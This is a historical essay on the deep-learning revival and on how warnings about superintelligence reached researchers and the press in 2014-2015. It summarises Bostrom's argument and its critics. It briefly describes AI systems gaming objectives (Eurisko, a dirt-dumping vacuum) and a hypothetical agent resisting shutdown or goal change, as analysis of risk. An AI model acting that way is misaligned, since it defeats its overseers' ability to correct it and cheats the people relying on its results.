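If E is the error, w a weight and ε a small step size, the rule in the last step is new w = old w − ε × slope, where the slope is the change in E per unit change in w. For example, if raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.02, the slope is 2. With a step size of 0.01, the program lowers that weight by 0.02.

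Nobody instructs the program to look for edges, but edge detectors often appear in its first layer, with detectors of corners and more complex shapes in later ones (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, *Neurons spike back*, 2018).

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had made back-propagation widely known in 1986, though others had found it earlier. Researchers then lacked data and computing power. A network with millions of weights can memorise a small collection of pictures, including incidental details such as the colour of the grass behind a cow, and then fail on new ones. This is called *overfitting*, and the most direct remedy is more examples. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun trained a network on 9,298 handwritten postcode digits. By the 2010s ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web, held about 14 million images.

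The computing power came from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games. GPUs draw game scenes by doing a huge number of simple calculations at once, and training a network requires much the same kind of arithmetic. In 2009 researchers found that GPUs could train a network up to 70 times faster.

### The lean years

When Hinton began his graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, the idea of reaching AI through neural networks was in disrepute, according to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM. Three years earlier, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that a network with only one layer of adjustable weights cannot compute some simple things, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. Extra layers remove that limit, and back-propagation gave researchers a way to train them. LeCun's digit reader went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996.

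Then neural networks went out of fashion again. Support-vector machines, a rival technique from 1992, worked very well on small datasets and came with a mathematical guarantee that training would reach the lowest possible error. Training is like walking downhill in a landscape where height represents error. A support-vector machine's landscape is a single bowl, so the walk always ends at the lowest point, but a neural network's has many valleys, and the walk may end in a poor one. LeCun replied that neural networks gave better results in practice, and accused his colleagues of an epidemic of "convexitis", after *convex*, the mathematical term for the bowl shape. When the main machine-learning conference refused the group's papers in 2007, the group held its own meeting in a nearby hotel.

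Cardon and colleagues interviewed three French computer scientists who took part in the revival. One recalled that nobody wanted to eat with LeCun when he was a guest professor at the laboratory. AI researchers at MIT had similarly avoided lunch with Hubert Dreyfus some forty years before. Although Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were unfashionable, they were inside the profession, unlike Eliezer Yudkowsky. They had professorships, a loyal funder in the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and a product that banks used.

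Citation counts show a more complicated history than these memories do. Cardon and colleagues collected 106,278 publications that used terms such as "perceptron" or "deep learning", and 65,522 that used terms from symbolic AI such as "expert system" or "theorem prover". They compared how many publications in each group other researchers cited from 1935 to 2005. Symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks led again from the mid-1990s.

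Neural networks' second lead in citations began just as the years that the interviewees remembered as a "colossal winter" were starting. Both can be true, because the citation series compares neural networks with symbolic AI, which had collapsed. Neither list of search terms includes support-vector machines, the technique that was actually displacing neural networks. The series also stops in 2005, so it covers the long period when symbolic AI overshadowed neural networks but not the reversal after 2009. In 2009 a professor could still tell a student that neural networks "don't work".

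The revival took place largely outside the leading AI centres at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, as Thomas Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM). Many neural-network specialists had trained in engineering, physics or psychology, and felt more comfortable outside AI conferences. When the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee in 2011, few were interested.

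### Speech, 2009 to 2012

The first clear successes came in speech recognition. The standard method had two parts. One estimated how well each short slice of sound matched each of thousands of speech fragments, and the other combined the fragments into likely words. Hinton's group replaced only the first part with a deep network, which took several neighbouring slices as input at once.

In 2009 Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton tried this on TIMIT, a small standard test of recognising individual speech sounds, and reported the results in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*. Their network narrowly beat earlier methods. By 2012 the best deep networks had an error rate of 20.5% on TIMIT, against 21.7% for the best conventional system.

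Larger tests were more convincing. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) brought together results from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The figures are percentages of words recognized incorrectly, except for Bing, where they are percentages of sentences with a mistake.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Deep network | Conventional, same data | Conventional, more data |
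|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 309 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 18.6 (2,000 hours) |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 17.5 | 18.8 | – |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4 | 36.2 | – |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3 | – | 16.0 (far more hours) |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 47.6 | 52.3 | – |

On telephone conversations the network made a third fewer errors, and a conventional system needed more than six times as much training speech to match it. The gains were smaller on broadcast news and on YouTube, where the network still got nearly half the words wrong. But the networks outperformed conventional systems on every task, and the results came from three companies that already had good systems. According to Haigh, Google soon put the method on Android phones.

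The researchers at first attributed too much of the gain to *pretraining*, in which each layer learns the structure of the sounds before the network is trained on labels. By 2012 Hinton and colleagues had found that pretraining lowered the error rate on telephone conversations by less than one percentage point. Most of the gain came from using the neighbouring slices of sound and from predicting much finer fragments of speech.

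### ImageNet, 2012

Jitendra Malik, a prominent computer-vision researcher, recalled in Communications of the ACM that he had been one of the sceptics. He told Hinton that neural networks would have to succeed on the field's own real-world images to convince its researchers, who regarded handwritten digits as a toy problem.

The ImageNet contest was such a test. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then labelled new photographs for which the organisers had withheld the correct answers. A program could give five labels for each photograph, and its answer counted as an error if none of the five was correct.

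*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now known as AlexNet. A version of it won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which did not use a deep network.

AlexNet had eight layers of adjustable weights. The first five were *convolutional*, meaning that each small detector slid across the whole image, so the network had to learn what an edge looks like only once, not separately for every position. Even so, it had 60 million weights and other adjustable numbers. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits. That was far too few to determine 60 million numbers, and the risk of overfitting was severe.

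Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced overfitting in two main ways. They trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, which gave them 2,048 times as many examples, though the copies were very similar. They also used *dropout*, switching off a random half of the units in two layers at each training step so that no unit could rely on particular others.

Training took five to six days on two graphics cards (GPUs) made for gamers. Hinton and colleagues had estimated that a GPU gave a speed-up of ten to a hundred times, so without the cards a single run might have taken from two months to a year and a half. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, as reprinted in 2017, said the results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". That sentence proved more important than the contest because it implied that progress no longer depended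 on new ideas about vision.

The result caused a stir at a computer-vision conference in October 2012. One scientist whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed remembered Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, asking LeCun whether these networks were fundamentally different from his networks of the 1980s. LeCun said they were exactly the same. The story is probably slightly embellished, since the interviewee got the winning error rate wrong, but LeCun's answer was close to the truth.

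### From the margin to the top

Malik was in the audience and remembered that people were impressed but doubtful. They asked whether the method would work for harder tasks, such as finding each object within a picture, and whether other groups could reproduce it. They also raised the old worry about poor valleys. Sceptics and believers both tested the method, and within a year or two other researchers had adapted the network to find objects, and students and company engineers could train such networks reliably. Nobody had a convincing proof that training would avoid the poor valleys, but in practice this hardly mattered. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, almost everyone in the next year's contest used neural networks, and by 2017 many entrants had error rates of about 5%.

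Google hired Hinton in 2013, and Facebook hired LeCun late that year to run a new AI laboratory. Bengio stayed in Montreal, where his group became one of the most sought-after places to study. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, another pioneer of neural networks.

Their standing changed so fast because the contest was public, the scoring was fixed in advance, and the margin was too large to explain away. The 2012 result answered doubts about neural networks but did not address whether AI was dangerous, and people who warned about loss of control had no comparable test to point to. The three men were mostly dismissive when those warnings became prominent, and Hinton and Bengio became alarmed only years later.

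### Why researchers changed their minds

The best account from inside the field of how these results affected opinion is the set of slides by Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel. The slides are undated, but they share their title, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with a session held on 4 January 2015. The programme of the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Selman as a speaker in that session, alongside Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk. The "5 years later" on the slides was therefore nearly six years after the panel met.

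Selman attributed the change mainly to machine perception, which had begun to work. For fifty years, researchers had developed methods of reasoning and planning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, but nothing did. Even the Stanford car that won the 2005 desert race, he wrote, drove around "blind". Once programs could turn images and sounds into usable descriptions, researchers could apply decades of older work to the real world. A result about labelling photographs could therefore matter well beyond image recognition.

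He also stressed that the success of deep learning was a surprise. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had moved away from them. The ideas had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman took this as evidence for the roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", that weak computers had been the main obstacle to AI. If that is right, machines may keep getting more capable as computers get cheaper, even without new insights. Finally, Google, Facebook and the Chinese company Baidu were investing in the field on an unprecedented scale.

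Selman's testimony is worth taking seriously because he had helped lead a panel that found the warnings alarmist. But he cited no survey for his claim that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds, and he made it at a meeting about AI safety, where it would be welcome. He also reported that more researchers thought human-level AI was approaching, but that they did not agree on what to do.

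Press coverage began to rise three years before AlexNet, so the new results cannot have caused the initial increase. They are a more plausible cause of the steeper increase after 2014, when deep-learning products had reached the public.

Many researchers, with good reason, saw progress in perception but no step towards general intelligence. AlexNet could sort photographs into 1,000 categories and do nothing else, and on images from the 2010 contest its first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time. Selman himself listed common sense as an unknown, using an example from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". The grammar allows "it" to be either the ball or the table, but people know it is the table because they know that Styrofoam is weak. Judea Pearl, who had won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities,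 later dismissed such methods as "just fitting a curve to data", and the psychologist Gary Marcus made similar criticisms for years.

The disagreement was over whether the same general learning method would keep working beyond perception. It had beaten specialised systems in two very different fields and improved with scale, but nobody had shown that it could reason or transfer what it learned from one task to another. As late as October 2021, IEEE Spectrum called it laughable to imagine asking an army's road-clearing robot for a cup of coffee, because deep-learning systems were built for narrow purposes. That was a fair description of AlexNet, but it is no longer true of deep learning. Neural-network language models now handle Etzioni's sentence easily, write software and prove theorems.

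### Google buys DeepMind

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that Shane Legg had founded with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI. The company was so secretive that its website had a single page. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* quotes Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, as saying that DeepMind was interested in deep learning and in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

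Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind but not the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), from the news agency AFP, gave a range of $400 million to $500 million. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, put the price at more than $500 million.

Two of the world's largest companies had now competed for a business built around AGI, a few years after colleagues, by Legg's account, had rolled their eyes at talk of it. This does not prove that Google shared the founders' forecast, because people who could train deep networks were scarce and valuable whatever they believed about the future. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quotes the technology site Re/code, which described the deal as largely a way to acquire talented people and said that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had led it himself.

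The ethics board is harder to explain as recruitment. Efrati, citing two people familiar with the deal, reported that Google had agreed to set one up to ensure that nobody abused the technology. Popular Science, in *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, called the board a reported condition of the sale but said it had no idea what that meant in practice. "Abuse" suggests people misusing AI, which is a different worry from machines escaping control. The early reports did not say who would sit on the board or whether it could stop anything.

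## 2014 to January 2015: Hawking, Musk, Gates and the open letter

In the year after Google bought DeepMind, three of the most famous people in science and business warned publicly that AI might endanger humanity: the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking; Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX; and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. None of them was an AI researcher. In January 2015 many AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter. Some newspapers reported it as another such warning, though its text was much milder.

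### One article, two headlines

In April 2014, Hawking, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* on the Huffington Post, an American news website. The article appeared as the film *Transcendence*, starring Johnny Depp as an AI researcher, opened. Tegmark and Wilczek were physicists at MIT, and Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the only AI researcher of the four.

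They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". They argued that no law of physics prevents anyone from arranging particles into something that computes better than a brain, and that such a machine could keep improving its own design, as Good had written in 1965. They said the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. They added that if an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would do more than promise to leave the lights on, but that this was more or less how people were treating AI.

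The point about physics shows that machines better than brains are possible, but not when they might come. The comparison with aliens assumes that the visitors have already set out.

The four also complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside a few small institutes. They named Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two newer ones, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Boston, which Tegmark had co-founded. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board (University of Cambridge, 6 May 2014).

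This first version seems to have drawn little notice. The blogger Eugene Wei quoted its closing paragraphs in *We should take Skynet seriously*, whose title refers to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The wellness author Deepak Chopra replied in *Why "Intelligent" Computers Are Dumber Than Your Ten-Year-Old* that he had smiled through most of it.

On 1 May the London newspaper The Independent ran the article again, now signed in the order Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014). The new headline had Hawking's name, a colon and then a question in quotation marks about whether people were taking AI seriously enough, but that question does not appear in the article. The other changes were trivial. The "worst mistake ever" became the worst "in history", the aliens' text message became a message, and the institutes were no longer described as "small". The Independent's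 notes on the authors gave their posts and prizes but not their ties to the institutes they recommended.

This time news sites covered it, mostly as Hawking's work alone. TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014) appeared four days later. Giant Freakin Robot's *Stephen Hawking Warns Against Artificial Intelligence* said that when Hawking issues a warning, "we generally listen carefully". The trade magazine Electronic Design named all four authors, but its headline, *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, named only Hawking.

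The text hardly changed, so the quality of the argument cannot explain why the second version did better. Hawking's fame is the obvious explanation, and the later headlines support it, since they named him and not Russell, who had co-written the standard textbook on AI. But Hawking had been the first author in April as well. In May his name moved into the headline, but the article was also now in a national newspaper, the headline was a plain question instead of an abstract phrase, and more readers had had a chance to see the film. Separating these effects would require publishing many articles with randomly assigned headlines. Press coverage also does not show that anyone was persuaded.

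### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out that summer. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile by Raffi Khatchadourian (2015), he said that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics kept away because they did not want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". To counter this reputation, he wrote about it as an analytic philosopher would, in small steps with many qualifications. He told readers that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones.

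Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, set out the main premises in a review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Machines have a fair chance of reaching human-level intelligence by the middle of the century, though it could happen much sooner or much later.
2. Digital minds have large advantages over brains, because people can copy them, edit them and give them more memory and speed. On this scale the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is small, so a machine that reaches the first may soon pass the second.
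3. The final rise could be fast enough for one project to leave all its rivals behind and impose its goals on the world, whatever those goals are.
4. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. A being as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, want only to count blades of grass.
5. Whatever its final goal, a capable agent will usually do better if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes cleverer and acquires resources. This is the *instrumental convergence thesis*.
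6. Such an agent does what its designers asked for, not what they wish they had asked for, and nobody knows how to specify a goal that is safe when a superintelligence pursues it literally. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" that seals them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.
7. So the default outcome is probably catastrophic. Because learning to control such a machine may take longer than building one, the research should start now.

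Step 6 is the point Wiener made in 1960 about the bottle factory. Bostrom also had a real example. In 1981 a program called Eurisko learned a naval war game by playing ten thousand matches against itself, and chose a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. It easily beat the human players at a national tournament, and they insisted on new rules. The next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Both times, the program did what the rules rewarded. Steps 2 and 3 explain why people might not get the chance to change the rules a second time, and step 5 explains why the machine might resist if they tried.

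Much therefore depends on the speed of the rise, for which Bostrom gave a simple formula:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the effort that goes into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a machine at level 100 has begun to do its own research, so that optimisation power equals its level, while recalcitrance stays at 10. It gains 10 points in the first month (100 divided by 10) and 11 in the second, and doubles its level in a little over seven months. Each later doubling takes the same time, so the growth is an explosion. But if recalcitrance rises in step with the level, to 20 at level 200 and 40 at level 400, the machine gains only 10 points every month. The first doubling then takes ten months, the second twenty and the third forty.

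The best early objections concerned this part of the argument. Bengio suspected that AI research might one day hit "a kind of wall" of growing complexity, which would mean recalcitrance rises steeply. He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Katja Grace, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, questioned the other half of the formula because she found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. The economist Robin Hanson attacked step 3. He argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate tools, so one project could not leave the world behind by improving any single part of it.

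If these critics are right, people will probably have time to notice a badly chosen goal and correct it, and the danger is smaller and more like the one Wiener described. Some danger would remain, because steps 4 to 6 do not depend on speed. But step 4 is only the claim that a clever machine could have a terrible goal. To show that it probably would, Bostrom needs step 6, a claim about what engineers did not yet know how to do. Brundage thought the book had not settled the question of an explosion but had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people could go on ignoring the risk. That verdict is fair, and much more modest than the claims that soon appeared in headlines.

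### The short versions

In August 2014 Musk recommended the book on Twitter, in a tweet quoted in the science writer Michael Shermer's *Apocalypse A.I.* "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In October he told an aerospace symposium at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He added that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level", according to IT Pro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*. The line people remembered, quoted in Sophos' *Artificial intelligence could make us extinct, warn Oxford University researchers* (2015), was "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." Musk said that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work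 out.

Hawking made his best-known remark in a BBC interview in December. He had motor neurone disease, and the BBC asked about his new communication system, which predicted his next word from what he had written before. As The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* recounts, he also brought up machines that might surpass people. He said full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". It would take off on its own and redesign itself, he warned, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

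Hawking kept the intelligence explosion, the most disputed part of Bostrom's argument, but left out why a machine that had outgrown people would harm them. Musk's comparison of AI to a demon kept the idea that its makers overestimate their control, but a demon is malicious, and according to steps 4 and 5 a machine needs no malice to do harm. Neither man had room to say that the danger might be decades away, so critics wrote articles refuting Musk by listing what AI could not yet do. Brundage complained that they had missed the argument, which was that the work would take so long that people should begin well before the machines arrived.

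A short version of the argument could keep some of this. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Tegmark asked readers to imagine that they were in charge of a hydroelectric plant and found an anthill in the area they were about to flood. They would drown the ants without hating them. He used King Midas to explain step 6, and put the timing at 20, 50 or 100 years. He left out the reasons for expecting a sudden rise, but conveyed steps 4 to 6 fairly well with these two examples. Musk's phrase "summoning the demon" was shorter and more frightening, and Musk was more famous than Tegmark.

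### Puerto Rico

From 2 to 5 January 2015, about seventy people met at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The Future of Life Institute organised it with the Cambridge centre, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had helped to found both, paid for it, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post by the Cambridge research centre CRASSH. The organisers invited no reporters and at first would not release a full list of participants, because they wanted researchers to speak freely.

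At Asilomar in 2009, AI researchers had discussed the early warners in their absence. In Puerto Rico both groups attended, including Bostrom, Shane Legg and Bart Selman. Someone had advised Tegmark to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but he told Khatchadourian that by the time of Bostrom's session "people were ready to listen to each other". On the Sunday afternoon Musk joined the session on the intelligence explosion. In *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015), Robert McMillan of Wired thought it remarkable that such a public figure was addressing a conference on AI ethics, long the domain of "obscure academics".

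In the slides he showed in that session, Selman suggested that researchers could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones. For AI in general, he preferred safeguards in the systems themselves, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors a running system. He credited Russell with the idea of building machines to be friendly by design.

Russell had been thinking about the subject longer than most of the people now in the news. The last chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig in the mid-1990s, was called "What if we succeed?", as the writer Calum Chace notes in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*. The April 2014 article was his first warning to reach a large public. He told colleagues a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear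 physicist, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in a newspaper the next day, went for a walk because he was irritated, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is impossible and that a breakthrough can come overnight, but not that one is coming, since people tend not to collect stories about the times when the doubter was right. But Russell used it to make a modest point. He told Khatchadourian that Bostrom and others had listed problems that would arise if people built a superintelligence, and that as far as he knew, nobody had proved those problems were not real.

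### What the letter asked for

On 11 January the Future of Life Institute released an open letter that Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes had helped to write, as Anne Ju reported in *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* (2015). The four-paragraph text is on the institute's website as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories observe that AI is making steady progress and becoming valuable to industry, and they recommend more research to make it robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They do not mention extinction or superintelligence, or ask anyone to slow down. They present the Asilomar panel as a forerunner.

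The letter was much milder than the article of April 2014. Both contain, almost word for word, a long sentence about everything civilisation has to offer being a product of human intelligence. In the article, this is followed by the claim that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, whereas the letter continues with a recommendation that researchers study how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

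The detail was in an attached document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) later published in AI Magazine under the same title as the letter. Much of it concerned the near future. Which jobs will machines take first, and what happens to wages? If driverless cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, would their makers get 20,000 thank-you notes or 20,000 lawsuits? Who answers for a weapon that chooses its own targets? For computer scientists there were four problems:

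- *Verification*: did I build the system right?
- *Validity*: did I build the right system?
- *Security*: can I keep unauthorised people from manipulating it?
- *Control*: if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?

The difference between the first two is important. Verifying a system means proving that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even with a flawless proof, the system can be harmful, because the world may not satisfy φ or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is required to pick up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. The designer should have required a clean floor. Nobody can prove that ψ is what people want, because there is no formal definition of what people want.

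This is Bostrom's step 6 without the superintelligence. It shows how the organisers found common ground, because someone who cared only about driverless cars and someone who feared extinction could both support work on validity.

A separate part of the document dealt with machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argued only that few researchers would confidently call the chance of such machines negligible, and that this was enough to justify a modest investment, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but an insurance policy pays out if the house burns down, while research on machines that do not yet exist may turn out to be useless for the ones that come. The argument therefore also assumes that early work will help. The document's examples of work that might help included a puzzle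 about machines that rewrite themselves. Because of a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, a formal system cannot in the obvious way prove that an equally powerful successor is trustworthy.

About seventy people signed at the start. By the time AI Magazine printed the letter (2015), there were nearly 7,000 signatories, among them many Fellows of the AAAI. They included the society's president, both chairs of the Asilomar panel, all three founders of DeepMind, Norvig, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and soon became one of the best-known critics of the warnings. Yudkowsky also signed. That was a gain in standing for someone who had received few replies from AI researchers before 2009, although researchers could sign the letter without endorsing his views, and even if they thought an intelligence explosion impossible.

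### What newspapers reported

The technology site CNET headlined its story *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's copy, and began with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave humanity. The BBC's story, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, named Hawking and Musk first among the signatories. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) began instead with Russell and the president of the AAAI, and named Hawking and Musk near the end.

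The BBC's headline was false, because the signatories wanted more research and proposed no limits on it. CNET's headline was exaggerated but had some basis, because the document attached to the letter discussed machines that surpass people, and the institute behind the letter existed to reduce existential risks. The news agency AFP reported the letter both quickly and accurately. On 12 January, its article *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) listed autonomous weapons, liability for driverless cars and loss of control as subjects that the signatories wanted people to study.

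In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Erik Sofge angrily accused his fellow journalists of pasting in old quotations from Hawking and Musk, who were talking about "a subject that is neither of their specialties", and not calling the people who had written the letter. When Sofge called them, Selman told him that the letter was meant partly to calm the public and that a machine takeover was "not that big of a worry for us", though he thought the problem deserved the attention of "a few people". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence.

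That month Selman told an audience in Puerto Rico that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, and he told a reporter that superintelligence worried him little. The two statements are compatible. He expected programs to match people at particular skills, such as vision and speech, within ten or twenty years, but doubted that they would become great programmers or mathematicians, because there might be fundamental barriers. He was roughly right about the particular skills, but programs have since overcome the barriers he suspected in programming and mathematics.

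Michael Littman (2015), an AI researcher at Brown University, also blamed the letter for "a new round of harrowing headlines". He wrote that machines would probably never enslave humanity. By then, however, press attention had shifted to Musk's money.

### Musk's gift and Gates's answer

On 15 January Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He presented himself as following the scientists. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), which carries the institute's announcement, quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers considered AI safety important and that he agreed with them. Sofge added an update to his article admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence, or perhaps underestimated how worried Musk was. The Christian Science Monitor headlined its report *Elon Musk spends $10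 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

Most of the money was for technical research, with the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015). The institute invited proposals and by the summer had chosen 37 projects. One, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, was a $136,000 study of how to keep weapons under meaningful human control. A further $1.5 million went to a centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, in which Bostrom's institute was one of the two partners. The Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, also contributed money.

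The applications probably did more for the subject's standing than the amount Musk gave. Khatchadourian observed that researchers applied for Musk's money rather than mocking him. Applying did not imply a belief in superintelligence, since scientists seek grants for many reasons and a proposal might only concern verifying the software of driverless cars. But AI safety now had a grant programme, with referees to compare and judge proposals. Bostrom's institute, which had opened ten years earlier, helped with the judging.

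Gates joined in at the end of the month. Answering questions on Reddit, he wrote, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." Later, during a talk in China, he recommended Bostrom's book and wondered how people could fail to see "what a huge challenge this is". He gave no new argument, but he had spent his career in software, so critics could not dismiss him as easily as they could a physicist.

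### How much the famous names mattered

The famous men brought coverage and got researchers to respond, since Sofge and Littman were answering headlines about them rather than Bostrom's chapters. Galanos traced the statements of such "expanding experts" from the press into government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found AI experts largely missing from these debates. Many AI experts had signed the letter, but that could not bring them into the public debate if reports quoted only Hawking and Musk.

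It is harder to show that the famous names changed researchers' minds. The Future of Life Institute had been planning the Puerto Rico meeting for at least six months, so planning must have begun by about July 2014, before Musk's tweet and Hawking's BBC interview. The other institutes were older still. Researchers who had become more concerned, or at least less dismissive, gave technical reasons. Selman cited machine perception and deep learning. Russell said that nearly every colleague he talked to had seen progress they "just didn't expect", and mentioned a four-legged robot that kept its balance when its designer kicked it.

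Tom Mitchell, who had been on the Asilomar panel, told Khatchadourian that human-level AI is very far away if the brain is a collection of a million separate tricks, one for smells and another for faces. If the brain depends on a couple of dozen general mechanisms, human-level AI may be much closer. Computer vision had begun to work without a million tricks, which supported the second possibility. Twenty-five years earlier, Mitchell had felt that there were "gaping holes" in what the field knew, but he no longer did.

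People sometimes misjudge why they changed their minds, and scientists would rather credit a result than a celebrity. But Hawking and Musk could not have supplied these reasons, which also fit the timing of the results.

The two kinds of influence also depended on each other. Hawking and Musk advised both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, whose board, according to TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI*, also included Morgan Freeman, one of the stars of *Transcendence*. Musk had learned the argument from Bostrom's book, and Bostrom had taken the comparison between the village idiot and Einstein from Yudkowsky. So when newspapers reported Musk's fears, they were passing on simplified versions of ideas that people with far less standing had worked on for years. Musk justified his gift by citing the researchers who had signed the letter, and reporters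 used his name to make the letter newsworthy.

In *Prometheus Wired*, an essay in New Left Review, Leonardo Impett places the AI safety movement in a tradition of physicists who popularise science, joined by wealthy industrialists. He warns against imagining that it arose among worried engineers in machine-learning laboratories. He is largely right about who was speaking in 2014, though he gives too little weight to Russell, and his account leaves open whether the speakers were correct.

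Bostrom had mixed feelings about his new audience. Most of the researchers who now took an interest in the effects of their work were thinking about privacy, jobs, weapons and driverless cars. He told Khatchadourian he was afraid these subjects would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", though he acknowledged that it might be useful to build bridges.

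## 2015 to 2019: how AI researchers answered the warnings

AI researchers could sign the open letter of January 2015 without embarrassment because it only asked for research. The headlines about demons and robot uprisings annoyed many of them, and from late 2014 prominent researchers responded in interviews and articles. They repeatedly made five replies: that the people giving the warnings were not AI researchers, that the danger was too remote to work on, that computational complexity limited how far a machine could improve itself, that the subject distracted from present harms, and that machines had no drive to dominate anyone.

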